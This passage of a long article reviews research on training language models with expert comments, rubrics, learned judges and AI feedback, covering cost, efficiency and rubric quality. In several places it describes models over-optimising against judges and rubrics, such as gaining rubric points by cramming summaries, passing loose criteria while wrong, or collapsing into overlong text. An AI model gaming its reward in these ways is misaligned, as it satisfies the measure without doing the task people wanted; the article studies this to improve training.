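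The ComplexConstraints and CoreCraft runs compared models before and after training. Neither they nor Rao and Callison-Burch's run included a second model trained on the same tasks with rubrics written by a language model. The results are good evidence that rubrics can serve as rewards, but they can't show how much of the gain depended on experts writing them.

The closest Surge's work comes to a comparison is with a separate project at Meta. Meta's model gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF after training on what Mehta and colleagues describe as human-written prompts with machine-written rubrics. Surge's model gained 8.4 points with far fewer prompts. The two projects used different models and training methods, and Mehta and colleagues call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". Surge has also described Meta's rubrics inconsistently. In December 2025, Surge AI credited a 13% gain,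 apparently from the same training, to "human-crafted rubrics".

Mehta and colleagues also cite RubricBench, a benchmark on which the same judge was about 27 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. This is a fairer comparison, but it measures how well a judge picks the better answer, not what a model learns from the judge's scores.

A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on the same prompts with the same judge, one using criteria written by experts and the other using criteria written by a model, and then have other experts compare their answers. It would also be worth testing whether a model could draft the criteria and an expert could correct them and run the flip test, which might preserve most of the benefit in a fraction of the hours. Mehta and colleagues suggest instead that experts write a small set of rubrics and a model produce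 many more from them.

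## An experiment on how much expert feedback a model needs

An expert usually finishes a rubric before training starts, so the rubric can't cover faults that appear only as the model changes. Experts could instead comment on some of the model's answers during training. Ye and Benton measured how many comments this takes in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They used a stronger language model in place of human experts, so the results directly show only how efficiently a weaker model can learn a stronger one's judgement.

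The stand-in also made the experiment affordable. To measure how much worse a cheap method does, researchers need to compare it with having an expert grade everything, which for one of the two tasks meant grading about 150,000 short stories.

### Two tasks and a training loop

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. Its instructions were to look for logical coherence and sound technique, and to mark down clichés, overwrought prose and explicit philosophising. LAMP's writers would mostly have agreed with these criteria. Claude wrote a detailed critique of each story and then scored it from 0 to 100.

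In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, received proposals for research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) and planned the best first experiment for each. Each plan had to take about a week to carry out and leave no design decisions open. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans on a scale where 50 matched the work of a median researcher in the field and 100 matched the work of a world-class researcher.

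The expert model was too expensive to grade every answer, or at least the experiment treated it that way. A weaker model, the judge, supplied the rewards, and training went round a loop:

1. The expert model grades a first batch of answers, and the judge learns from its critiques.
2. The language model trains by reinforcement learning on the judge's scores.
3. Training stops when over-optimisation sets in and the expert model's scores start to fall.
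4. The expert model grades a fresh batch of the model's current answers, the judge learns from those as well, and training continues.

Ye and Benton updated the judge at fixed intervals rather than waiting for quality to fall in each round. They updated it every 500 or 800 training steps for stories and every 250 for plans when they fine-tuned it, and found that the exact interval mattered little. Each step of story training used 64 new stories, so in the fine-tuning version that used the least expert feedback, the judge scored 32,000 stories between updates, while the expert model graded 1,500. Ye and Benton also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which allows more over-optimisation.

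### What the cheaper methods recovered

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{R_{\text{method}} - R_{\text{start}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{start}}}$$

Each $R$ is an average score from the expert model. $R_{\text{start}}$ is the score before training, $R_{\text{full}}$ is the score after training with the expert model grading every answer, and $R_{\text{method}}$ is the score after training with a method that uses less expert grading. Full expert grading raised the stories' average score by 39 points, so a method that raised it by 31 points would have a PGR of about 80%.

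| Source of the reward | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert model grades everything | 39-point gain | 18-point gain |
| Weak judge with no expert feedback | 8% recovered | 39% recovered |
| Judge with expert feedback in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert judgements | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on expert feedback | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer; 100% with 3 times fewer | 100% with 10 times fewer |

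Recovering 80% on the stories amounts to 31 points, which is more than the 18 points from recovering everything on the plans.

The simplest method is to put feedback in the judge's prompt, because this doesn't change the judge's parameters. Ye and Benton tried two versions. In one, a language model compared the expert model's gradings with the weak judge's and wrote a rubric to make the judge grade more like the expert model, focusing on what made one story better than another. The same rubric applied to every story, whereas Surge's experts write a separate checklist for each prompt. In the other version, the judge's prompt contained examples of the expert model's gradings, chosen for each writing prompt.

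For stories, the prompt methods raised the gain from about 3 points to as much as 14. For plans, they did no better than the weak judge did without expert feedback. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit grading guidance. The judge for the plans may already have learned most of what a rubric could contain, but been unable to apply it as consistently as Opus did.

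Fine-tuning the judge worked much better. In the main version, the judge learned to reproduce the expert model's whole grading, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. Ye and Benton tried three amounts of feedback for the stories:

| Setting | First batch | Each later batch | Total after three later batches | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100% |
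| Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 22,500 | About 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 7,500 | About 80% |

The light setting used three times as much feedback as the ultra-light one and recovered about as much. Training became unstable in later rounds of both. Ye and Benton kept the training settings the same in every experiment to make the comparison fair, and they think tuning those settings might prevent the instability. If so, 7,500 judgements might be enough to recover more than 80%.

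The first batch has to be large because the story judge's agreement with the expert model fell when fine-tuning began and recovered only after thousands of examples. In the ultra-light setting, where the first batch was small, Ye and Benton compensated by training on it nine times instead of three. A developer with only a few hundred comments might do better to put them in the judge's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them.

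### Why a judge stops working

A judge can be wrong about scores and still train a model well. Reinforcement learning of this kind compares several answers to the same prompt, so a judge that gives every story ten points too many does no harm. Ye and Benton derive an approximation for how much one small training step should change the expert's average score:

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta \, \mathbb{E}\left[ R_{\text{expert}} \cdot A_{\text{judge}} \right]$$

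Here $\eta$ is the step size, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an answer, $A_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's score for that answer minus the judge's average score for the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers.

Suppose the expert gives two stories 70 and 50, and the judge gives them 60 and 50. The judge's average is 55, so the values of $A_{\text{judge}}$ are 5 and −5. The average product of these values and the expert's scores is (70 × 5 + 50 × (−5)) / 2, or 50. A positive result means that training on the judge's scores should improve the stories. A judge that gave 90 and 80 would get the same result, but one that gave 50 and 60 would get −50, and training on its scores should make the stories worse.

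In practice, the approximation mostly predicted improvement even while the expert model's scores were falling. Ye and Benton attribute this to the way stories improve gradually but can collapse suddenly, when the model starts producing text that is incoherent, invented or far too long. Agreement between the judge and the expert model also fell as training went on, and fell faster for judges that were easier to exploit.

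A developer who wants to stop at the right moment therefore has to keep checking with the expert. Measuring agreement cleanly took on the order of a thousand expert judgements, and a developer who needed that many at every check would lose a good part of the savings.

### Comments compared with scores

Ye and Benton also trained a judge on the expert model's scores alone. This judge output a single number instead of text, as an ordinary reward model does, and received as much data as in the heavy setting. Over-optimisation set in within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert model, but the agreement then collapsed again. With the same amount of data, the judge that learned from full gradings trained the model for 800 steps at a time and recovered the whole gap.

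Another version did the reverse, keeping the expert model's comments and discarding its scores. Ye and Benton put the comments in the judge's prompt and had the judge use them to grade the story with its own scores. They discarded any grading that mentioned the comments, then fine-tuned the judge to produce the remaining gradings without seeing the comments. The fine-tuned judge recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a judge trained on an equal number of full gradings.

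Using comments alone could be useful with human experts, who find it hard to score consistently. The writers in LAMP scored so differently that the researchers had to put their scores on a common scale. If comments alone are enough, a developer can skip that step.

Comments probably help because many different rules can explain the same scores. A score from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits of information. If the better stories in a batch also happen to be shorter, a judge can predict the scores fairly well by counting words, and the language model will soon learn to write shorter stories. A comment that the last paragraph explains the theme to the reader rules out the word-counting explanation.

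But the judges differed in more than their training data. The judge trained on comments wrote a critique before giving a score, while the score-only judge gave a score straight away. Reasoning in words before scoring could account for some of the difference in their results, regardless of the training data.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, come closer to separating the two, and their comments came from people. The team, at Alibaba, trained judges that explain themselves before choosing the better of two answers. Such a judge can easily be right for the wrong reason, since guessing succeeds half the time. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its explanation failed to match the human annotator's 26% of the time, and for one small judge the figure was 44%. (Some of these explanations may have been sound but different from the annotator's.)

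To fix this, they gave the judge a point for the right choice and a bonus if its main arguments overlapped with those in a human comment from Nvidia's HelpSteer3. A second model, GPT-5-mini, measured the overlap. In a check on 49 examples, GPT-5-mini correctly judged whether an explanation was sound 86% of the time with the human comment for comparison, and 49% without it.

Both versions of the judge reasoned in words, but only one received the bonus. For a judge with 7 billion parameters, the bonus improved accuracy on all seven tests, raising the average from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second average as 64.8%, which doesn't match its seven scores.) This difference is much smaller than the one Ye and Benton found, though accuracy on fixed tests may understate the bonus's effect. When the team used each judge to train a language model, four other LLM judges preferred the model trained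 with the bonus judge 52% of the time and the other model 39%. With the bonus, the judge's explanations also used words like "unusable" and "incorrect" more often and words like "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

The usefulness of a comment depends on what the commenter knows. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) describes training small models to carry out multi-step tasks using critiques from a larger model. It reports that success fell by 7.5% on average when the larger model could no longer see the correct actions and the grading criteria. Replacing the larger model's detailed instructions on how to critique with minimal ones made much less difference. If this holds for people, finding experts who understand the task matters more than training them to write feedback.

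Developers can also train a model without a judge. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, trained a model to produce answers that fit a given comment, so that a developer could later supply a favourable comment and get a good answer. On summarisation, this method matched standard reinforcement learning while using 20% as many samples.

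### What the savings would be worth

Human experts take longer and cost more than Opus, which can grade a story in moments for a small fee. If an expert earns $50 an hour and takes half an hour to read a story and write a detailed critique, each judgement costs $25. For comparison, LAMP's writers earned about $33 an hour.

| Method | Judgements | Hours of work | Cost | Gain in story score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
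| Expert grades every story | 150,000 | 75,000 | $3,750,000 | 39 points |
| Fine-tuned judge, heavy | 50,000 | 25,000 | $1,250,000 | 39 points |
| Fine-tuned judge, ultra-light | 7,500 | 3,750 | $187,500 | About 31 points |
| Feedback in the judge's prompt | 3,000 | 1,500 | $75,000 | Up to 14 points |

Grading everything would take 37 people working full-time for a year. The ultra-light setting would take two people, and each point of improvement would cost about $6,000. Moving from the ultra-light to the heavy setting would cost over $1 million more for the last eight points, or about $133,000 a point.

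The figures leave out computing, recruitment, quality checks and the extra judgements needed to notice over-optimisation. They also leave out the time training would have to pause while experts read each batch. Each later batch in the ultra-light setting contains 1,500 stories, or 750 hours of reading, which would take a team of 20 experts about a week.

### Collecting feedback again as the model changes

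Those pauses would be unnecessary if experts could give all their feedback at the start, but a judge given feedback only on the starting model's stories can't reliably assess later ones. Ye and Benton tested this by training Qwen3-8B again from the same starting point with the judges saved from each round. The first-round judge, which had feedback only on the starting model's stories, couldn't recover the full gap. The second- and third-round judges could, without any further feedback.

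The comments on later stories were therefore worth collecting, and they remained useful, at least for training the same model again. A stronger model would probably make mistakes that none of the comments covered.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied repeated rounds of feedback with ordinary comparisons. They trained a very small model (410 million parameters) and used a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Each of four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation generally decreased from round to round, but improvement slowed after the third, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth with every method they tried. Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked far better than using only the latest ones, so old feedback was still useful after the model had changed.

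A developer could also update its models much more often. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Google model on comparisons in batches of 64, updating both the reward model and the language model after every batch. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 answers, and the system used the reward model's estimate of its own uncertainty to choose which two to show the rater. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the model did as well as one trained on 200,000 comparisons collected in advance.

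Aouad and colleagues' theoretical limit doesn't apply to feedback chosen this way. The result shows how much the choice of feedback can matter and that bare comparisons can be efficient. Ye and Benton's score-only judge failed within 200 steps, but that may not matter much if the judge gets new feedback after every step.

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to reach a thousandfold, making a million comparisons as effective as a billion. They extrapolate this from runs of at most 200,000 comparisons. The rater was again a model, this time one trained on real human choices, and they also used it to evaluate the results.

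The tenfold saving that Asghari's team found can't be multiplied by Ye and Benton's twentyfold saving, because the two studies used different baselines. Asghari's team compared fresh feedback with feedback collected in advance. Ye and Benton's baseline was an expert grading the current model's answers at every step, so its feedback was already as fresh as possible.

Wang and colleagues found a case where repeated updates need no new human work. Alongside their judge, they trained a second model to predict whether an explanation would match a human's, so that they could use data without human comments. This second model became less accurate as the judge changed, unless they kept updating it. They could update it with the comments they already had, because the judge was writing new explanations for the same pairs of answers, and a person's comment on a pair stays relevant however often the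 judge reconsiders it. A comment on one story, by contrast, is little help in evaluating the next.

### How far the results carry over to people

Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. Runs on the same data with different random starting points varied noticeably, though less than the methods differed from each other. The finding that score-only training fails is probably reliable, since it failed in every round. The difference between 80% and 100% is less certain, and two tasks are too few to predict results on others.

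The larger doubt is about using Opus as the expert. Opus applied the same instructions to every story, while human experts get tired and disagree with each other. LAMP's writers differed even about which passages needed editing. A judge that learns from several such people has to learn an average of their tastes or keep track of who said what, and either could require more examples. On the other hand, a person might notice things that Opus misses, and those comments could be more useful than any in the experiment.

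Opus also judged whether the stories had improved, so the 39-point gain means that Qwen3-8B learned to write stories that Opus scores highly. No professional writers evaluated the stories, and they may not agree that the stories are better. Haiku and its expert model both come from Anthropic, which may have made it easier for Haiku to learn the expert's standards for the plans.

Finally, the expert in both tasks was more capable than the model it was correcting, so the experiment doesn't cover cases where the model is better at the task than the people giving feedback.

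### Measurements with human experts

*FLOORA* (Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to measure how much a model improves with different amounts of feedback from human experts. A team at the design-software company Autodesk trained small models to lay out apartments, corridors and stairwells inside a building's outline. Ten practising architects rated four layouts at a time, ranked them and corrected the best one. A rating of 4 meant that an architect could fix the layout in about a minute, and a 1 meant that fixing it would take more than five. The team updated the model between rounds, so the architects were always correcting its recent work.

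The final dataset had about 10,000 corrected layouts and 90,000 comparisons. The table shows how often one of the models passed every automatic check on its first attempt when tested on the outlines of real buildings.

| Stage of training | Passed every check |
|---|---|
| Before any feedback from architects | 23.8% |
| After fine-tuning on architects' corrections | 37.4% |
| After reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards only | 74.7% |
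| After reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards and a reward model trained on architects' rankings | 79.3% |

The biggest improvement came from rules that a program can check, such as whether rooms overlap, partly because the test consists of the same rules. A layout can pass them all and still have an unpleasant corridor, which is the kind of flaw the architects were there to notice. An AI judge that compared images of the layouts preferred the version with the architects' reward model when the language model was large enough, but not for the smallest one tested.

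To see how much feedback was necessary, the team retrained the model on the first 1,500 examples, then the first 3,000, and so on up to 9,000. They describe diminishing returns and suggest that developers could plot performance against the amount of feedback to decide when to stop paying for more. But they also report that the largest gains came at 3,000 and 9,000 examples, especially on real buildings. Since 9,000 was the last step, more feedback might have helped further. The later examples also came from better versions of the model, so the results don't separate the effect of more feedback from the effect of feedback on a better model's outputs.

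*VisJudge-Bench* (2025) has a clearer curve, though it measures how well a judge learned to rate the quality of charts and didn't use the judge to train anything else. As the training data grew to 2,442 examples, the correlation between the judge's ratings and people's rose from 0.341 to 0.639. About 42% of that improvement came between 500 and 1,000 examples, after which progress slowed. Ye and Benton's story judge needed thousands of examples before fine-tuning helped at all, so how many examples are useful depends on the task and the judge.

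Neither study had experts compare the results blind at each amount of feedback. Doing so for stories would be expensive but feasible. At the illustrative rate of $25 a judgement, repeating the ultra-light setting with human writers would cost about $190,000. The researchers could save the judge after 3,000, 4,500, 6,000 and 7,500 comments, train a model with each saved version, and pay other writers to rank the stories. This would show whether the last 1,500 comments improved the stories, though not what 150,000 judgements could have achieved.

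## Model judgements in place of human ones

Ye and Benton used Claude as their expert partly because human experts would have cost too much, and developers make the same substitution when they train real models. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 to replace human judgements about harm. People wrote a list of principles. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against those principles and rewrote them, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and Anthropic trained a reward model on its choices. Human annotators still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

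Researchers call such judgements AI feedback. In 2023, a team at Google trained one summariser on AI feedback and another on human feedback. People preferred both to an ordinary fine-tuned model at nearly the same rate, 71% of the time for AI feedback and 73% for human feedback. AI feedback has since become routine. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that language models labelled much of the preference data that developers share publicly, and Surge AI used a model for all the grading in its rubric training.

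### Labelling comparisons

Summaries are fairly easy to judge. Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI wanted to find out what people add on a wider range of tasks, so they collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and began correcting them.

In the first stage, people checked a small set of comparisons and language models labelled a larger one. The team trained a reward model on the larger set and tested it on the human-checked set. For each comparison the reward model got wrong, the system found up to eight similar ones for the language models to label next. The language models' prompts included similar human-checked comparisons as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons. In the second stage, language models and the reward models from the first stage sorted through the remaining tens of millions of comparisons without human involvement.

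The team kept 26 million comparisons. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on these, averaged 85.8 on seven tests, while the best earlier open model, nearly nine times as large, averaged 73.8. The team then reversed the labels on some of the comparisons it had thrown out and added them back. This raised the average to 88.6, evidently because many of the public labels had been backwards.

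The team reran the first round with parts of the process removed to see where the improvement came from. Filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. Human filtering raised the score 2.3 points above the starting model's.

How much people helped depended heavily on what they had to work with, as a further experiment found.

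| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting reward model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus guidance on each comparison | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus outside tools and a full set of rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

A language model drafted the guidance, which described the type of task, how subjective or controversial it was, and what a good answer should contain. Under the full rules, annotators had to check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also consult AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves.

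Each set-up used a different batch of comparisons. Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may reflect only differences between the batches. People who saw only the conversation and the answers may have contributed as little as the language models did alone. The 3.2-point gain is much too large for batch differences to explain, but it came from people and machines working together. Some of it may have come from the search engine, because the experiment had no version in which a language model used the same tools and made the final decision.

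Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, got a more striking result: labels from very small models beat the human labels in the same dataset. The labellers had 125 million and 500 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a current chatbot. Each learned from 30% of a dataset's labels and then labelled the other 70%. The team used the new labels to train larger models (1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters) with DPO, and gave each comparison a weight according to the labeller's confidence:

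$$C = 2\big(\mathrm{sigmoid}(r(a) - r(b)) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $r(a)$ is the labeller's score for the preferred answer and $r(b)$ is its score for the other. A four-point difference gives a weight of 0.96 and a 0.2-point difference gives 0.10, so the near tie has about a tenth as much influence on training.

On an Anthropic dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, this method beat ordinary training on all the human labels, even when the labeller had learned from only 20% of them, or about 34,000. Training on only the 30% of comparisons on which the labeller was most confident also beat training on the human labels.

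A likely explanation is that people label close calls inconsistently. A model that learns from thousands of labels averages out some of the inconsistency, and it is confident mostly when one answer is clearly better. But the human labels covered every comparison, including close calls, and each label counted equally. Human labels on the clear cases alone might have worked just as well.

The study is also weak evidence about experts. Crowdworkers labelled Anthropic's dataset, and the small models had learned from those labels. GPT-4 produced the labels in UltraFeedback, another of the three datasets. A reward model rather than human judges scored the results, and the team ran each experiment once.

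This kind of training on human labels is still useful now that strong models exist. Gehrmann compared prompted models with an older model trained on a large collection of human ratings, testing how well each could check whether a summary is faithful to an article. The older model's verdicts correlated with people's at 0.59, while none of the prompted models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got above 0.50. Part of the older model's advantage may come from having learned the annotators' quirks. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Two models can agree because they make the same mistakes, so a developer can't treat their agreement as a sign that they are right.

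### Writing rubrics

Writing a rubric is harder for an expert than labelling, because the expert has to decide what matters before seeing an answer. Surge AI cites *RubricBench* as evidence that people write better rubrics than models do. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built RubricBench from 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, taken from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, in which people had already chosen the better answer. In many of these pairs, the worse answer was much longer, better formatted or more confident.

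Nine annotators, some of them doctoral students in computer science, wrote the rubrics, each with two to ten yes-or-no criteria. For each rubric, two annotators wrote separate versions after seeing only the prompt, and a senior reviewer merged them. Language models then judged the pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric. Results for four of the seven judges appear below. Guessing would score 50%.

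| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubrics than with their own. Giving the models more attempts at writing a rubric didn't help. Sampling up to 32 rubrics barely changed Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy, which stayed at about 57%, while two criteria picked at random from the human rubric raised it to 75.4%.

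The gap could mean that the generated rubrics were bad or that models are bad at applying them. To find out which, the team had two people judge 100 of the pairs with both kinds of rubric. They were right 92% of the time with the human rubrics and 61% with Gemini's. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Replacing the human judges with Gemini lowered accuracy by seven to nine points, while replacing the human rubrics lowered it by about 30. With 100 pairs, each figure could be off by as much as ten points, so chance could explain the difference between judges but not the difference between rubrics.

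In one example of a generated rubric going wrong, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL, a standard database query language, into queries for the database MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to admit that and to define which cases it covers. The generated rubric was written as if the request were realistic, and required specific software libraries and a specific design pattern. It therefore favoured an answer that wrongly claimed to handle every case over one that admitted its limits.

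Another user wrote "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gave no interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed. In safety cases, the generated rubrics often left out the requirement to refuse.

The 30-point difference is probably larger than a developer would see on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with misleading surface features. Without a rubric, some judges did worse than guessing. Judges also made mistakes with good rubrics. One noted that an answer lacked the complete replacement code the rubric required, but still chose it because it explained the problem better.

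### Rubrics that look complete

*AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026), a study of AI agents, seems to contradict RubricBench. A language model wrote rubrics for tasks such as using websites and combining software services. Each rubric had five weighted headings, each with descriptions of five levels of performance. Five experts rated rubrics for 60 tasks from 1 to 5 on whether the headings were relevant, avoided overlap and covered everything that mattered.

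| Source of the rubric | Relevance | Lack of overlap | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic headings (helpfulness, safety, fluency) | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| Manual template for the whole domain | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Language model, for the task | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Expert, for the task | 4.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ding's experts rated the rubrics by reading them, while the people in RubricBench used them to choose between two answers. A rubric can look nearly complete and still lack the one criterion on which two answers differ. Every criterion in the generated SQL rubric was about converting SQL, and a reader who hadn't noticed that the request was unrealistic might well have given the rubric a 4.

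The tasks also differ. An agent working on a website usually has an explicit goal, while the hard prompts in RubricBench depend on requirements that the user never stated. Even so, the generated agent rubrics sometimes missed unusual cases that experts had included, such as what to do about a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to block automated visitors). One such omission barely lowers a completeness score, but it matters a lot whenever an agent meets a CAPTCHA.

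The generated rubrics were useful in practice. On web tasks, a judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.79 when it used AdaRubric, compared with 0.64 when GPT-4o judged without a rubric. But Ding did not test the judge with the experts' rubrics on the same tasks, so it's unclear how much the missing headings lowered the correlation.

### Repairing generated rubrics

A developer can improve the rubrics a model writes by showing it good examples. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tried this with the physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, wrote rubrics that matched the physicians' poorly when it had only the conversation. When the prompt also included the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar conversations, found by a search system, the model's rubrics were closer to the physicians', and a judge that used them was better at telling good answers from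 bad.

The bad answers in this test were easier to spot than RubricBench's. The researchers produced them by having a model satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions, so many would have been obviously irrelevant. The method also needs rubrics that physicians have already written for similar questions, so it is more useful for extending a large collection of rubrics than for starting one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, used no human rubrics. They argue that generated rubrics omit essential criteria or word them too loosely, and that a model in training will learn to exploit these flaws. In their simplest example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The generated rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks.

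Their method looks for such gaps before training starts:

1. A language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion in the rubric.
2. A second model confirms that the answer really has a serious fault.
3. A third model revises the rubric so that the bad answer fails, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work.
4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change.

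This resembles Surge AI's flip test, except that a model looks for the weaknesses. Across nine sets of comparisons, judges chose the better answer 70.1% of the time with the original rubrics and 77.1% with the repaired ones. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came from better criteria.

When a model only described possible faults in the rubric, without writing out bad answers, accuracy rose to just 71.7%. The repaired rubrics, used as rewards to train three small Qwen models, gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, though GPT-4.1 rather than people judged the outputs.

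However, a model can only exploit an omission that it can detect. If neither the attacking model nor the model that checks its answers detects that a request is unrealistic, the rubric still won't cover the problem after seven rounds. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the checking model's mistakes can end up in the rubric. They did not compare their repaired rubrics with expert-written ones, so it's unknown how much of the gap in RubricBench this method would close.

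### Judging prose

Models also have trouble with priorities when they criticise fiction. For *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), Rashkin, Clark and colleagues introduced faults into 1,300 stories and asked language models for feedback. The models' comments were mostly specific and accurate, but they often missed a story's biggest problem and misjudged when to criticise and when to praise. A writer could still find such comments useful, but training on them would steer a model towards fixing the smaller faults.

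More recent models also have trouble recognising expert prose. Researchers at Meta removed one section, such as the introduction or conclusion, from published scientific papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write a replacement of about the same length. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *Aligning Autoresearch*, the two models then judged the results, and preferred the machine's version to the original between 63.5% and 84.6% of the time. With rubrics that GPT-5.6 had helped to generate, they preferred it every time. (The research group Epoch AI also reported in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work.)

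The rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention. Models therefore gained points for cramming a summary of the whole paper into each section, and human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose. Training a model with these rubrics as rewards would teach it to write worse.

Li and colleagues corrected the rubrics without asking any expert for new judgements. They assumed that the published section was better and worked backwards:

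1. A language model writes rubrics, following a general instruction on how to write them.
2. A judge uses the rubrics to score the original sections and the machine-written ones.
3. Another model sees where the machine scored higher and revises the instruction to favour the original.

In their first trial, this took seven rounds and sections from just 13 papers. On papers the process had not used for revision, the average score of the original sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the machine-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded economy and careful selection.

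This method could easily go wrong, because rubrics that merely detected machine writing, as Pangram does, would also favour the originals. The researchers told the revising model to widen the gap for reasons of quality and not because of "superficial tells", but it may not have managed this. Better evidence that the rubrics measured quality is that the original sections' lead over GPT-5.6's grew with the quality of the writing, from 0.37 points for poorly written papers to 0.95 for average ones and 1.39 for well-written ones. If the rubrics had only detected human authorship, the three gaps should have been about the same.

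The team then used such rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B to write paper sections, story continuations and Wikipedia article sections. The scores below come from the revised rubrics, with the human original set at 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
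| Sections of Wikipedia articles | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The model had trained on most of these rubrics and its competitors had not, so the comparison favours it. In blind tests, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one in 16 of 18 sections from their own papers and in 19 of 20 stories. They were experts on their own papers, but they had also designed the training and may have recognised its effects. Nobody compared the trained model blind with the human originals or with a leading model.

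The model also over-optimised for the rubrics used in training. After one round of training on papers, it scored 11.0 on those rubrics, higher than the human authors. On a second set, which the team had revised to catch the model's remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round of training corrected this.

The average sentence in the stories grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the original authors' writing, and the rubric score did not reveal the problem. The team then added a reward from a simple program that compared features of the stories, such as sentence length and punctuation, with those of the author's text. The average fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

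Good rubrics also needed a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B itself applied the revised rubrics, it still preferred machine writing for stories and Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues suspect that a weak judge partly explains why the Wikipedia training achieved so little, even though they used a much larger Qwen model as the judge for it.

### The human work underneath

Each of these methods replaced a different part of an expert's work, and most of them relied on something people had already produced.

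| Method | What models took over | Human work it relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Judging which answer is less harmful | Written principles, and comparisons of helpfulness |
| Liu and colleagues | Checking most of 26 million comparisons | A smaller set that people had checked with tools |
| Afzali and colleagues | Labelling 70% to 80% of a dataset | The remaining labels |
| Ding | Writing rubrics for agents' tasks | None for the rubrics; people's ratings to test them |
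| Dhole and Agichtein | Writing rubrics for new medical questions | Physicians' rubrics for similar questions |
| Yang and colleagues | Writing rubrics and finding their gaps | None for the rubrics; existing benchmarks to test them |
| Li and colleagues | Writing criteria for prose and applying them | Published papers, books and Wikipedia articles |

Models did best at applying a standard set by someone else. Gemini judged almost as well as people when given a human rubric, and a model with a few hundred million parameters was enough to extend a set of human labels. Models were much less reliable at deciding what the standard should be, particularly when the user hadn't stated it. One judge that preferred a machine's introduction could recognise the better one after the criteria changed.

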